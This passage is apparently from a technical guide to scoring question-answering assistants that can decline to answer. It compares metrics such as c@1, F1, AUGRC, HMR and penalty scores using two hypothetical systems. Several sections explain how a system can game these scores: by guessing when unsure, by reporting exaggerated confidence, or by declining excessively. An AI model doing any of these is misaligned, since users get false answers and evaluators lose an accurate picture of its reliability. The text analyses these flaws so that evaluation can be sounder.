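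In the test with 1,000 questions, the evaluator collects forced answers to the 100 questions A declined and the 500 B declined, along with a confidence for each. The results at three answer rates are:

| Questions answered | A: right | A: precision | B: right | B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 270 | 54.0% | 380 | 76.0% |
| 900 | 410 | 45.6% | 402 | 44.7% |
| 1,000 | 420 | 42.0% | 406 | 40.6% |

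When both systems answer 500 questions, B leads by 22 percentage points, which is far too much to be chance. When both answer 900, A leads by 0.9 points, but the standard error is more than 2 points if the two results are treated as independent, so A may not be better there. If each system's right answers are spread evenly between 500 and 900 answers, the curves cross at an answer rate of about 87%.

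The table also shows how much of the gap in wrong answers came from the thresholds. At their original thresholds, A gave 490 wrong answers and B gave 120, a difference of 370. If A answered only the 500 questions where its confidence was highest, it would give 230 wrong answers. So 260 of the 370 came from A answering more often, and the other 110 from its less reliable confidence scores. A's developer could remove most of the difference by changing only the threshold.

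Ferrucci and colleagues' two theoretical systems give reference points for judging A's and B's confidence. With uninformative confidence, A would have about 210 right among 500 answers, and with perfect confidence it would have all 420. It actually has 270, which is 29% of the way from the lower figure to the higher. B has 380, which is 87% of the way from 203 to 406. Better confidence could therefore add up to 150 right answers for A but only 26 for B, so B would have to find more of the right answers in the first place to raise its precision much further at this answer rate.

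There is little reason to let B answer more than 500 questions, since the next 400 would add 22 right answers and 378 wrong ones. For A, the next 400 would add 140 right and 260 wrong. These counts measure the effect of a looser threshold better than the two precision figures do, because precision at 900 answers mixes the new answers with the first 500.

### What a single area can hide

The area averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. In the example with ten questions, A's area is nearly twice B's, but B has the lower error rate only at answer rates below 80%. The two systems have the same error rate at 80% and 90%, and A has the lower rate at 100%. A company that wanted at least eight questions in ten answered should, if anything, prefer A, even though B has the smaller area.

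Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, suggest averaging over only part of the curve when some answer rates are irrelevant. They also argue that an error rate at a fixed threshold describes the risk in a particular application, while a measure covering all thresholds helps researchers who develop general methods without knowing where others will set the threshold.

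Their main criticism concerns confident mistakes. A wrong answer in position i raises the error rate at that point and at every later one, and it raises it most where there are few answers. Its total contribution to the area for n questions is

(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

With ten questions, a mistake in first place adds 0.293 to the area, one in second place adds 0.193 and one in last place adds 0.010. The mistake in second place alone accounts for more than half of A's total area of 0.346.

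Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. They call this the *generalized risk*, and the area under its curve the AUGRC. A mistake in position i now adds (n − i + 1)/n² to the area. With ten questions, that is 0.10 in first place and 0.01 in last. A's AUGRC is 0.21 and B's is 0.16, so B still leads, though by less. For a large test, AUGRC is the probability that, when two questions are picked at random, the answer with the higher confidence is wrong.

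Adding more questions does not remove the difference in weighting. With 1,000 questions, a mistake in the first position adds about 7.5 times as much to the ordinary area as a mistake in an average position, and about twice as much to the AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of calculating confidence on six image datasets, and the top three differed between the two measures on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, one method scored better on the ordinary area than another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. This happened because a handful of very confident mistakes outweighed hundreds of others. The researchers found that many of the images behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled.

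Mislabelled questions could do the same in a test of an assistant. If a marker wrongly rejected B's most confident answer of the ten, B's area would rise from 0.197 to 0.490 and B would appear worse than A. Its AUGRC would rise less, from 0.16 to 0.26, but still enough to put B behind A. Neither measure is reliable with so few questions. In a larger test, it is sensible to check the labels of each system's most confident mistakes by hand.

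Still, there is an argument for weighting confident mistakes heavily, because a developer can remove an uncertain mistake by raising the threshold, but a mistake made with the highest confidence will reach users at any setting. Which weighting is better depends on how much harm such mistakes do, which averaging over thresholds doesn't measure. For choosing between two finished assistants, the curves are more useful than either area, since a reader can see where they cross and ignore the part that doesn't matter.

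### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The systems that entered TREC in 2002 estimated confidence from clues such as the type of question, and some learned which clues to trust from earlier years' questions. Neural networks later supplied a probability with each answer, but this probability was often too high on unfamiliar questions. Kamath, Jia and Liang showed this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained a system on SQuAD and tested it on a mixture of questions from SQuAD and five other datasets. With a threshold on its own probabilities, the system could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. They then trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong, using examples that included some unfamiliar questions. This raised the answer rate to 56% at the same accuracy.

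A developer can also ask a current language model how sure it is. This works even with commercial models that don't provide the probabilities of the words they generate.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested whether a prompt alone could make models better at declining to answer. Their prompt, also called I-CALM, asks the model to state its confidence in each answer, announces a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The rewards appear only in the prompt and don't affect the model's training.

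A lower error rate among answers would not have been enough to show that the prompt worked, since a model can achieve that by declining much more often and withholding many right answers too. So Zong and colleagues added a second stage. Whenever a model declined, they required it to give its best guess. The guesses made it possible to calculate:

- the share of wrong candidate answers that the model declined to show (errors caught)
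- the share of right candidate answers that it showed (right answers kept)

Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score that is 1 for perfect declining and 0 for declining at random.

Of system A's 1,000 candidate answers, 580 are wrong. It declines 90 of these, catching 15.5% of its errors, and keeps 410 of its 420 right answers, or 97.6%, for a score of 0.13. System B catches 474 of its 594 errors and keeps 380 of its 406 right answers, for a score of 0.73. The score changes with the threshold, but that explains only a little of the gap. If A answered 500 questions, as B does, its score would be 0.25.

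Zong and colleagues' main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and things. They compared I-CALM with simply allowing the model to say "I don't know" and with thresholds on the model's stated confidence or word probabilities. They set the thresholds to match I-CALM's answer rate.

| Model | Method | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Errors caught | Right answers kept |
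|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission to decline | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission to decline | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Threshold on stated confidence | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% |
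| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission to decline | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Threshold on stated confidence | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Threshold on word probabilities | 44.7% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% |

The model with the lowest error rate in the table, 12.1%, answered one question in 500. Allowing GPT-5 mini to decline also cut its error rate, but the model then declined more than half of the questions it would otherwise have got right.

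The evidence for the I-CALM prompt is mixed. Zong and colleagues report that its score for declining, averaged over the three models, was 28.7% higher than that of the strongest comparable method. It was 78% higher with Llama 3 8B, the weakest of the three models, and 16% higher with Gemini, but 8% lower with GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5 mini, a plain threshold on stated confidence gave fewer wrong answers than I-CALM did at the same answer rate.

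Forced answers also have a weakness, because a model may answer less carefully once it has declined. Careless guesses would add wrong answers to the declined questions and make the decision to decline look better than it was. This may have happened here. Based on the published rates, and counting forced guesses, Llama got about 30% of all questions right under the plain threshold and about 27% under I-CALM. The totals for the other two models fell by about one point. Even so, Llama gave more right answers that users would see. Without the forced guesses, it answered about 21.7% of all questions correctly under I-CALM, compared with 19.2% under the plain threshold, at the same answer rate.

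Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with parts of the prompt removed one at a time. Without the request for a confidence, the answer rate fell from 56% to 25% and the score for declining fell from 0.44 to 0.30, so the model was withholding many more good answers. Without the rewards, the answer rate rose to 76%, and the share of answers that were wrong rose from 36% to 43%. Yet in a test without the five principles, raising the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should have made the model more cautious, barely changed the error rate, which went from 41.8% to 42.5%.

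The results also show that confidence can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide to which answers to show. Confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right. A system that gave every answer a confidence of 0.4 and was right 40% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help it decide which answers to show. Llama's word probabilities were better calibrated than its stated confidence but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 mini's confidence was better calibrated under I-CALM, but the plain threshold led to better decisions.

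Every PopQA question has an answer, so these experiments measure only whether a model declines when it doesn't know the answer. A handbook assistant also has to decline when the handbook doesn't contain the answer. A model's curve could therefore look much better on PopQA than on the 1,000 handbook questions, 300 of which have no right answer.

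## Scores that put a price on wrong answers

A risk-coverage curve shows how a system's errors grow as it answers more questions, but not how many questions it should answer. The right number depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. Some scores include an explicit penalty for wrong answers, while others have a penalty implied by the formula, which the evaluator may never notice.

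### The penalty score

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a decline earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. L is the *error penalty*, and the score over n questions is

penalty score = (right answers − L × wrong answers) / n.

The penalty also determines how confident a system should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that its top answer is right, taking into account that the question may have no answer.

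1. Answering earns p − L × (1 − p) points on average.
2. Declining earns 0, so answering pays only if p − L × (1 − p) > 0.
3. Rearranging gives p > L / (1 + L).

The table shows this threshold for four penalties, with the scores of systems A and B at their original settings.

| Error penalty L | Answer only if p exceeds | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.08 | 0.26 |
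| 3 | 75% | −1.06 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 90% | −4.00 | −0.70 |

With no penalty, the score is hits@1 on the displayed answers, and A leads. A gives 30 more right answers than B and 370 more wrong ones, so A is better only if L is below 30/370, or about 0.08. A developer who chose A would have to believe that the benefit of one right answer outweighs the harm of twelve wrong ones.

Even if A answered only the 500 questions it was most confident about, its score at L = 1 would rise from −0.08 to just 0.04, well below B's 0.26.

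A score is positive only if precision among answers is above L / (1 + L). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a penalty of 9, where a model must get at least 90% of its attempted answers right to avoid a negative score. B's precision of 76.0% is just above the 75% needed at L = 3. At L = 9 both systems have negative scores, while a system that declined every question would score 0. If wrong answers did that much harm, the company would do better to switch off both assistants than to run them as they are.

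#### Where the penalty comes from

The values 1 and 0 only set the scale. With any other values for the three outcomes, the penalty is

L = (value of declining − value of a wrong answer) / (value of a right answer − value of declining).

Suppose staff who get no answer from the handbook assistant have to email the personnel department. If a right answer saves five minutes compared with emailing, and a wrong one takes an extra 20 minutes to correct, L is 20/5 = 4 and the threshold is 80%. The I-CALM prompt's rewards (1 for right, −1 for wrong and 0.4 for declining) give L = 1.4/0.6 ≈ 2.3, so a model that followed them would answer only when its confidence was above 70%.

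An evaluator may also want to reward a justified decline, since it correctly tells the user that the handbook has no answer. Adding b points for each justified decline has the same effect on comparisons between systems as raising the penalty for a false answer to an unanswerable question from L to L + b, because any answer to such a question is wrong. With L = 1 and b = 1, A scores −0.02 and B scores 0.52.

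#### Penalties in exams

Teachers have long used penalties to discourage guessing in multiple-choice tests. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies several of their marking schemes to language models. Under *negative marking*, a wrong choice among m options loses 1/(m − 1) points, so blind guesses score zero on average. With four options, L is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%, the chance of guessing right. A student who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing among the other three. An assistant marked this way would score zero with three wrong answers for every right one, so the penalty is too small for most uses. The paper finds that negative marking ranks models much as plain accuracy does.

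A second scheme, *confidence-based marking*, lets the test-taker choose the stakes:

| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | p |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| High | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

Medium confidence gives the highest average score when p is between 67% and 80%, and high confidence does above 80%. This scheme could suit an assistant that labels some of its answers as tentative. It would not discourage wild guesses, though, since a wrong answer with low confidence carries no penalty.

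### c@1

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, objected to fixed penalties. They took the penalty score with L = 1 and rewrote it, without changing the order of any systems, as

right answers / n + 0.5 × declines / n.

In this form, each decline counts as half a right answer. Peñas and Rodrigo asked why the credit should be half, and why it should be the same for every system regardless of how well the system answers. The same rewriting works for any penalty L if L / (1 + L) replaces 0.5, so the credit for a decline always equals the confidence threshold.

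They proposed to treat declined questions as though the system would have got some share of them right. They considered several estimates of that share and rejected these five:

| Assumed share right among declined questions | Objection |
|---|---|
| 0 | A decline is worth no more than a wrong answer |
| 1 | A system that never answers gets full marks |
| 1/2 | The credit is the same for every system |
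| The precision among answers | The score is then just precision, and a system can answer one easy question and decline the rest |
| The error rate among answers | A system can answer one question wrongly, decline the rest and get almost full marks |

They settled on the share of all questions that the system answered correctly. The result is *c@1*, short for "correctness at one":

c@1 = (right answers + declines × right answers / n) / n.

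A system that answers everything gets its ordinary accuracy, and one that declines everything gets 0. Declining at random never raises the score, because the lost right answers outweigh the credit for declining.

Peñas and Rodrigo illustrated c@1 with results from CLEF 2009, a European evaluation with 500 questions about EU legislation. The table adds the penalty score for comparison.

| Run | Right | Wrong | Declined | c@1 | Penalty score, L = 1 |
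|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| icia091ro | 237 | 156 | 107 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| uaic092ro | 236 | 264 | 0 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| loga092de | 187 | 230 | 83 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| base092de | 189 | 311 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.24 |

The top two runs had almost the same number of right answers, but icia091ro gave 108 fewer wrong ones. Both have an accuracy of 0.47, but their c@1 scores are clearly different. The two German runs show the same pattern. These examples are good evidence that an evaluation should account for declines, but not that c@1 is better than a fixed penalty, because any penalty above zero also ranks icia091ro above uaic092ro, and any penalty above 0.025 ranks loga092de above base092de.

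#### The threshold implied by c@1

Although c@1 has no stated penalty, it does imply a confidence threshold. Write R for right answers and D for declines.

1. The formula simplifies to c@1 = R × (n + D) / n².
2. If the system answers one more question instead of declining it, D falls by 1 and R rises by p on average. The expected score becomes (R + p) × (n + D − 1) / n².
3. This is an improvement if p × (n + D − 1) > R.
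4. In a large test, declining therefore pays when p is below R / (n + D), the number of right answers divided by the sum of all questions and declined questions.

The threshold is 410/1,100, or 37%, for A and 380/1,500, or 25%, for B. A weak system with 100 right answers and 500 declines would gain from answering whenever it was more than 7% sure, while a strong one with 900 right answers and 50 declines would need to be more than 86% sure. This difference is hard to justify from a user's point of view, since a false answer about parental leave does the same harm whichever system gives it.

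The threshold implied by c@1 can lead a developer to choose the wrong setting. A's c@1 is 0.451 when it answers 900 questions and 0.405 when it answers 500, so tuning for c@1 would favour answering 900, even though that gives 490 wrong answers instead of 230. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, answering 500 scores higher.

The formula also assumes that every question has an answer. Peñas and Rodrigo had in mind reading tests in which exactly one option is correct. On the handbook questions, a perfect assistant would answer 700 correctly and decline the 300 that have no answer, but its c@1 would be only 0.91. B's score of 0.570 includes credit for its 500 declines as if 190 of them had been right answers. When B was forced to answer those 500 questions, it got only 26 right, and 260 of them had no answer.

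Counting justified declines as right answers would raise A's score to 0.489 and B's to 0.794, but a system that declined everything would then score 0.51, more than A. It is safer to keep c@1 for tests whose questions all have answers. *A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) lists c@1 as the measure for treating declines differently from errors, because wrong answers undermine trust in a legal question answering system. The same caution applies to these systems if some of the questions fall outside the documents.

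### F1 and the 50% limit

For an answer-or-decline assistant, the F1 score that the WIKIQA researchers used simplifies to

F1 = 2 × right answers / (answers given + answerable questions).

A's F1 is 820/1,600, or 0.513, and B's is 760/1,200, or 0.633. Unlike MRR, F1 falls with every false answer, including false answers to unanswerable questions.

But F1 falls only a little. Write G for answers given and N for answerable questions, so that F1 = 2R / (G + N). One more answer, with probability p of being right, changes F1 to 2(R + p) / (G + N + 1) on average. This is an increase if p is greater than R / (G + N), which is half of the original F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 50%, however much harm wrong answers do. The threshold is 26% for A and 32% for B.

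Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the equivalent result for classifiers whose confidence scores are accurate probabilities: the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. They contrast this with decisions based on fixed penalties for errors, where the threshold depends only on those penalties. With F1, whether a system should answer one question depends on all the others in the test. A system that is 10% sure of an answer should give it if that is the answer it is most sure of. But if it is also 50% sure of a large number of other answers, the best F1 is about 2/3, so it should give only answers it is more than a third sure of and withhold the 10% one.

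Lipton and colleagues also showed that a classifier with no useful information gets its best expected F1 by labelling every item positive. For an assistant, this means answering every question. F1 therefore doesn't reward caution in a system that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, although that system's users have the most to gain from caution.

Wei and colleagues define a similar score for a benchmark in which every question has an answer. It combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with its precision, the share of its answers that are correct. A model that answers everything and gets 30% right scores 0.30. A model with 80% precision reaches the same score with 19% of all questions right. The score therefore rewards caution, but Wei and colleagues warn that guessing still improves it when a model is at least 50% sure of its answer. They note that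 a fixed penalty for wrong answers avoids this problem.

An evaluator can raise the limit by using F-beta, the general version of F1, to give precision more weight. The threshold is then the score divided by 1 + β², so a β of 0.5 allows thresholds of up to 80%. Choosing β is at least as arbitrary as choosing a penalty, and harder to explain.

### Combining answering and declining

Some newer scores measure answering and declining separately and then take the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two figures. Zhong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RevisitQA*, use one for questions about short videos, some of which the model cannot answer from the footage it has seen. With a as the share of answerable questions answered correctly and d as the share of unanswerable questions declined, the score is

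H = 2 × a × d / (a + d).

A system that always declines or never declines scores 0. In *RevisitQA*, each question has three possible answers and an option to decline, and random choices can score at best 0.268. On the handbook questions, A scores 0.298 (a is 0.586 and d is 0.200) and B scores 0.668 (a is 0.543 and d is 0.867).

H has a serious gap because it counts a wrong answer to an answerable question the same as a decline. If A declined all 250 of the answerable questions it got wrong, its score would not change. The penalty for answering an unanswerable question also varies between systems. For A, avoiding one such answer raises H as much as about 20 more right answers would. For B, which already declines most of these questions, avoiding one raises H slightly less than one more right answer would.

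A system can also score well on H by declining too often. On the part of *RevisitQA* with indoor scenes simulated in AI2-THOR, the two highest H scores came from models that declined 100% and 90% of the unanswerable questions but also 51% and 60% of the answerable ones. In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues gave five models only the last 16 frames of each video. Median accuracy on answerable questions fell from 63.5% to 60.9%, but the models declined more unanswerable questions, and median H rose from 0.320 to 0.369. Some users might accept that trade, but to judge it they would need to see both the accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions declined.

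#### Two F1 scores in one

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) proposes the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for declining. The F1 for answering works like the F1 above. The F1 for declining combines the share of declines that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that were declined. Those shares are 60/100 and 60/300 for A, which give an F1 for declining of 0.300, and 260/500 and 260/300 for B, which give 0.650. The combined scores are 0.378 for A and 0.642 for B.

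An and Xu designed this to measure the effect of training, so their "unknown" questions are the ones the original model got wrong, and the set differs from model to model. To compare two assistants, an evaluator should use the same labels for both, as the figures for A and B do.

Wrong answers to answerable questions lower this score, but often by less than declining those questions would. If J is the number of justified declines, each wrong answer to an answerable question adds 2J to the denominator of the combined formula, while each decline of an answerable question adds R + J. The decline therefore lowers the score more whenever right answers outnumber justified declines, as they do for both A and B. If B declined one of the 80 answerable questions it gets wrong, its users would be better off, but its score would fall slightly.

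### The Reliability Score

An and Xu offered their measure as a replacement for the *Reliability Score*, which Hongshen Xu and colleagues had proposed in 2024 to balance helpfulness against errors:

Reliability Score = answer rate × (1 − wrong answers / n) + (1 − answer rate) × right answers / n.

This is 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.500 for A and 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.630 for B.

An and Xu show how this score fails on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. A perfect system declines them all and scores 0, because its answer rate and its number of right answers are both 0. A worse system that makes up answers to half of them scores higher, at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.

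Few evaluators would use such a one-sided test, but ordinary tests have the same problem. Changing a decline to a wrong answer changes the Reliability Score by (D − G − 1) / n², where D is the number of declines and G the number of answers. The change therefore raises the score when declines outnumber answers by more than one. More generally, answering one more question raises the expected score if p, the chance of being right, exceeds (G − D + 1) / n, which is roughly the answer rate minus the share declined. This threshold is a sensible 80% for A but practically zero for B, so almost any guess would raise B's expected score.

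Researchers still use the score. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a method for deciding when to decline to answer. The method replaces the names in a question and its evidence with invented ones, then checks whether the answer changes to match. They chose its threshold to maximise the Reliability Score on 500 separate questions.

Nguyen and colleagues counted only declines as correct on one of their datasets, FaithEval. With the model LLaMA 4 Scout, one existing method declined 31.0% of the questions and had a Reliability Score of 0.572. Another declined 56.1%, so it was right far more often, but it scored only 0.507. These scores are too high for the formula above, so they must have calculated the score somewhat differently, but their version has the same kind of flaw. They also report the share of questions declined, which lets readers see the problem.

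### Scoring the confidence itself

All the scores so far depend on what the system shows its users. Sakai, in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, instead scores the confidence attached to each answer. Overconfidence means high confidence in a wrong answer, and underconfidence means low confidence in a right one. Sakai argues for measuring them separately because they may need different remedies, and a developer might otherwise reduce one by making the other worse. The two parts are:

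- the reward for avoiding overconfidence, which is 1 minus the average confidence in wrong answers
- the reward for avoiding underconfidence, which is the average confidence in right answers

Their harmonic mean is the *Harmonic Mean of Rewards*, or HMR. In one of Sakai's examples, a system answers nine questions and gets seven right. Its confidence in the two wrong answers is 0.4 and 0.6, so the first reward is 0.5. The second reward is its average confidence in the right answers, 0.629, so HMR is 0.557.

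If the system's confidence in one wrong answer rises from 0.4 to 0.6, HMR falls to 0.489, as it should. But expected calibration error, a popular measure of calibration, improves from 0.178 to 0.156. This measure groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. Here the group's average confidence had been too low, so a more confident mistake brought it closer to the group's accuracy. Sakai proved that HMR never improves when a system becomes less sure of a right answer or surer of a wrong one, and gave counterexamples showing that four existing measures lack this property.

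That paper used only invented data, but *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) applied HMR to language models that judged whether search results were relevant. On one dataset, a model had a reward of 0.932 for avoiding underconfidence but only 0.171 for avoiding overconfidence, which means its average confidence was 93% when it was right and 83% when it was wrong. Its HMR was 0.289, and the two rewards show that the score was low because the model was highly confident even when it was wrong.

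HMR can be gamed too, because a system can raise it by exaggerating how certain it is. Suppose a system has ten answers that are each 90% likely to be right and ten that are each 10% likely, and the results match those odds. If it reports these probabilities honestly, both rewards are 0.82, and so is HMR. If it reports 100% and 0% instead, HMR rises to 0.90. The one-answer version of the Brier score is simpler and avoids this problem. It is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over the answers. Lower is better, and the honest system scores 0.09 while the exaggerating one scores 0.10. Sakai's counterexample to the Brier score applies to a version that also includes the probabilities of the other candidates.

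HMR also doesn't measure how often a system is right. A system with one right answer out of 1,000 would get full marks if its confidence were 1 for that answer and 0 for the others. NTCIR-19 R2C2, a shared evaluation that concludes in December 2026, therefore reports accuracy as well. Sakai, Tao and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* that it uses film questions with a single answer each, and leaves out questions with false premises because they would need special handling. They object that a proposal by Kalai and colleagues for scoring "I don't know" responses ignores how uncertain the system was. The degree of uncertainty matters if users see the confidence or another program relies on it. If an assistant shows one answer or none, confidence affects users only by determining whether an answer passes the threshold.

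We can calculate HMR for A and B from their forced answers if we count displayed answers as confidence 1 and declined ones as confidence 0. The two rewards are then the previous section's shares of errors caught and right answers kept. A scores 0.268 and B scores 0.861.

### Is a fixed penalty arbitrary?

Peñas and Rodrigo are right that nothing in a test set determines L, and Wei and colleagues also call the choice "somewhat arbitrary", although they recommend the score to anyone willing to choose a value. Wrong answers may also harm some users of the same assistant more than others. A wrong answer about office parking wastes a few minutes, while one about a visa deadline could make someone lose a job.

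But a score still determines how much wrong answers count, even if nobody chooses that weight. The table shows how high an answer's chance of being right must be for giving it to raise each score, based on A's and B's current results.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty score, L = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty score, L = 3 | 75% | 75% |
| c@1 | 37% | 25% |
| F1 | 26% | 32% |
| Reliability Score | 80% | 0% |

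An evaluator who uses any of the last three also sets a penalty for wrong answers, and that penalty differs for each system. It would be hard to explain to the company's staff why B should guess more readily than A under c@1 but less readily under F1.

The application can also justify a particular penalty. At a workshop in December 2025, a group discussing systems for law, finance and medicine raised the idea of "risk of decision", meaning how severe the practical consequences of a wrong answer would be (Sakai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems*). L is a simple way to express this severity, which is separate from how likely the answer is to be wrong. An evaluator could set a different L for each type of question, with a higher one for visas than for parking.

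The same group noted that in high-stakes work, a few severe failures may be unacceptable even if average performance looks strong. This is a problem for any average, including the penalty score. With L = 9, nine right answers about parking would cancel out one disastrous answer about a visa. A separate limit on severe errors suits such cases better than an ever larger penalty.

The exact value of L often doesn't matter. If one system gives more right answers and more wrong ones than another, the two tie when L equals its extra right answers divided by its extra wrong ones. A and B tie at L = 0.08, and hardly anyone would set L that low for a staff handbook. The choice between A's settings is less clear. Answering 900 questions instead of 500 adds 140 right answers and 260 wrong ones, so the two settings tie at L = 0.54. A company that thinks a wrong answer does about half as much harm as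 a right one does good would have to estimate L more carefully or accept either setting.

### Choosing a score

B leads A on every score in this section except the penalty score when L is below 0.08. The scores differ more in what developers would do next to improve them.

| Score | What it needs | Price of a wrong answer | How a system can exploit it | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty score | Right and wrong answers, and a value for L | L, the same for every system | Declining everything, if its score would otherwise be negative | Choosing an assistant or threshold for a known purpose |
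| c@1 | Right answers, declines and total questions | Low for weak systems, higher for strong ones | Guessing at low confidence, if it is weak | Tests in which every question has an answer |
| F1 | Right answers, answers given and answerable questions | Never more than a right answer is worth | Guessing whenever its confidence is above half its F1 | Comparison with published F1 results |
| Harmonic mean H | Labels for answerable and unanswerable questions | Nothing on answerable questions, variable on others | Declining freely, or guessing on questions it knows are answerable | A quick check of both abilities, with the two shares beside it |
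| Harmonic mean of two F1 scores | The same labels | Variable, and often less than an unjustified decline | Guessing on questions it knows are answerable | Measuring the effect of training on one model |
| Reliability Score | Right answers, wrong answers and declines | Depends on the answer rate, and can be negative | Adding wrong answers once it declines more than half of the questions | Only for comparison with earlier papers |
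| HMR | A confidence for every answer, including forced answers | Depends on the confidence, not on whether users see the answer | Reporting confidences of 0 and 1 | Diagnosing over- and underconfidence, with accuracy beside it |

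## How the choice of score reorders language models

Benchmarks for language models seldom use MRR, because a chatbot gives one answer instead of a list. Most report accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, which equals hits@1 on the displayed answer. Unlike MRR, accuracy gives no credit for right answers that users never see. But it gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for declining to answer, and the ranking of current models changes when a score distinguishes the two.

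### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this way of scoring is one reason why models hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Their argument starts with pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. They compare writing statements with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid, where half the test statements are valid and half are random errors. They prove that a model that is bad at the easier task must also write false statements:

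error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues expect to be small after pretraining. Birthdays are a hard case because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny, and no pattern in the text helps a model judge a date it has never seen. They also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

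Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but accuracy gives developers no reason to do this. Accuracy is the penalty score with L = 0, so guessing never scores worse than declining. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays will get about one right and 364 wrong. This raises its accuracy slightly, while an error penalty of 1 would lower its score by 363 points. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that declines whenever it is unsure and one that guesses instead. The guessing model has the higher accuracy even though the cautious one never gives a false answer.

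OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Precision among answers | 46% | 24% |
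| Penalty score, L = 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |

The older model, o4-mini, is more accurate by two percentage points but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. It would be the better choice only for someone who values one right answer more than avoiding 24 wrong ones. The trade-off is like the one between systems A and B, but even worse.

The example shows that accuracy can hide a large difference in errors. The two models differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that accuracy scores caused the errors. Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

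Leaderboards may not be the only reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the human ratings that developers use to train models. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model can get a higher rating by inventing an answer than by admitting it doesn't know. The paper adds that using another language model as the judge makes this worse. If so, new scoring rules for benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

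### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues think a few more hallucination tests would achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for declining to answer. Under its marking guide, "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable reply that contains false statements.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the existing tests so that each question tells the model to answer only if it is more than a stated percentage t sure. The instruction would also state the scoring: a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. The penalty and threshold are related as in the previous section, but the model is now told the penalty.

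An evaluator can ask the same questions with several values of t. As t rises, the model should answer less often, and at least a fraction t of the answers it still gives should be right. Vempala calls this *behavioural calibration*, and it doesn't require the model to report its confidence as a number.

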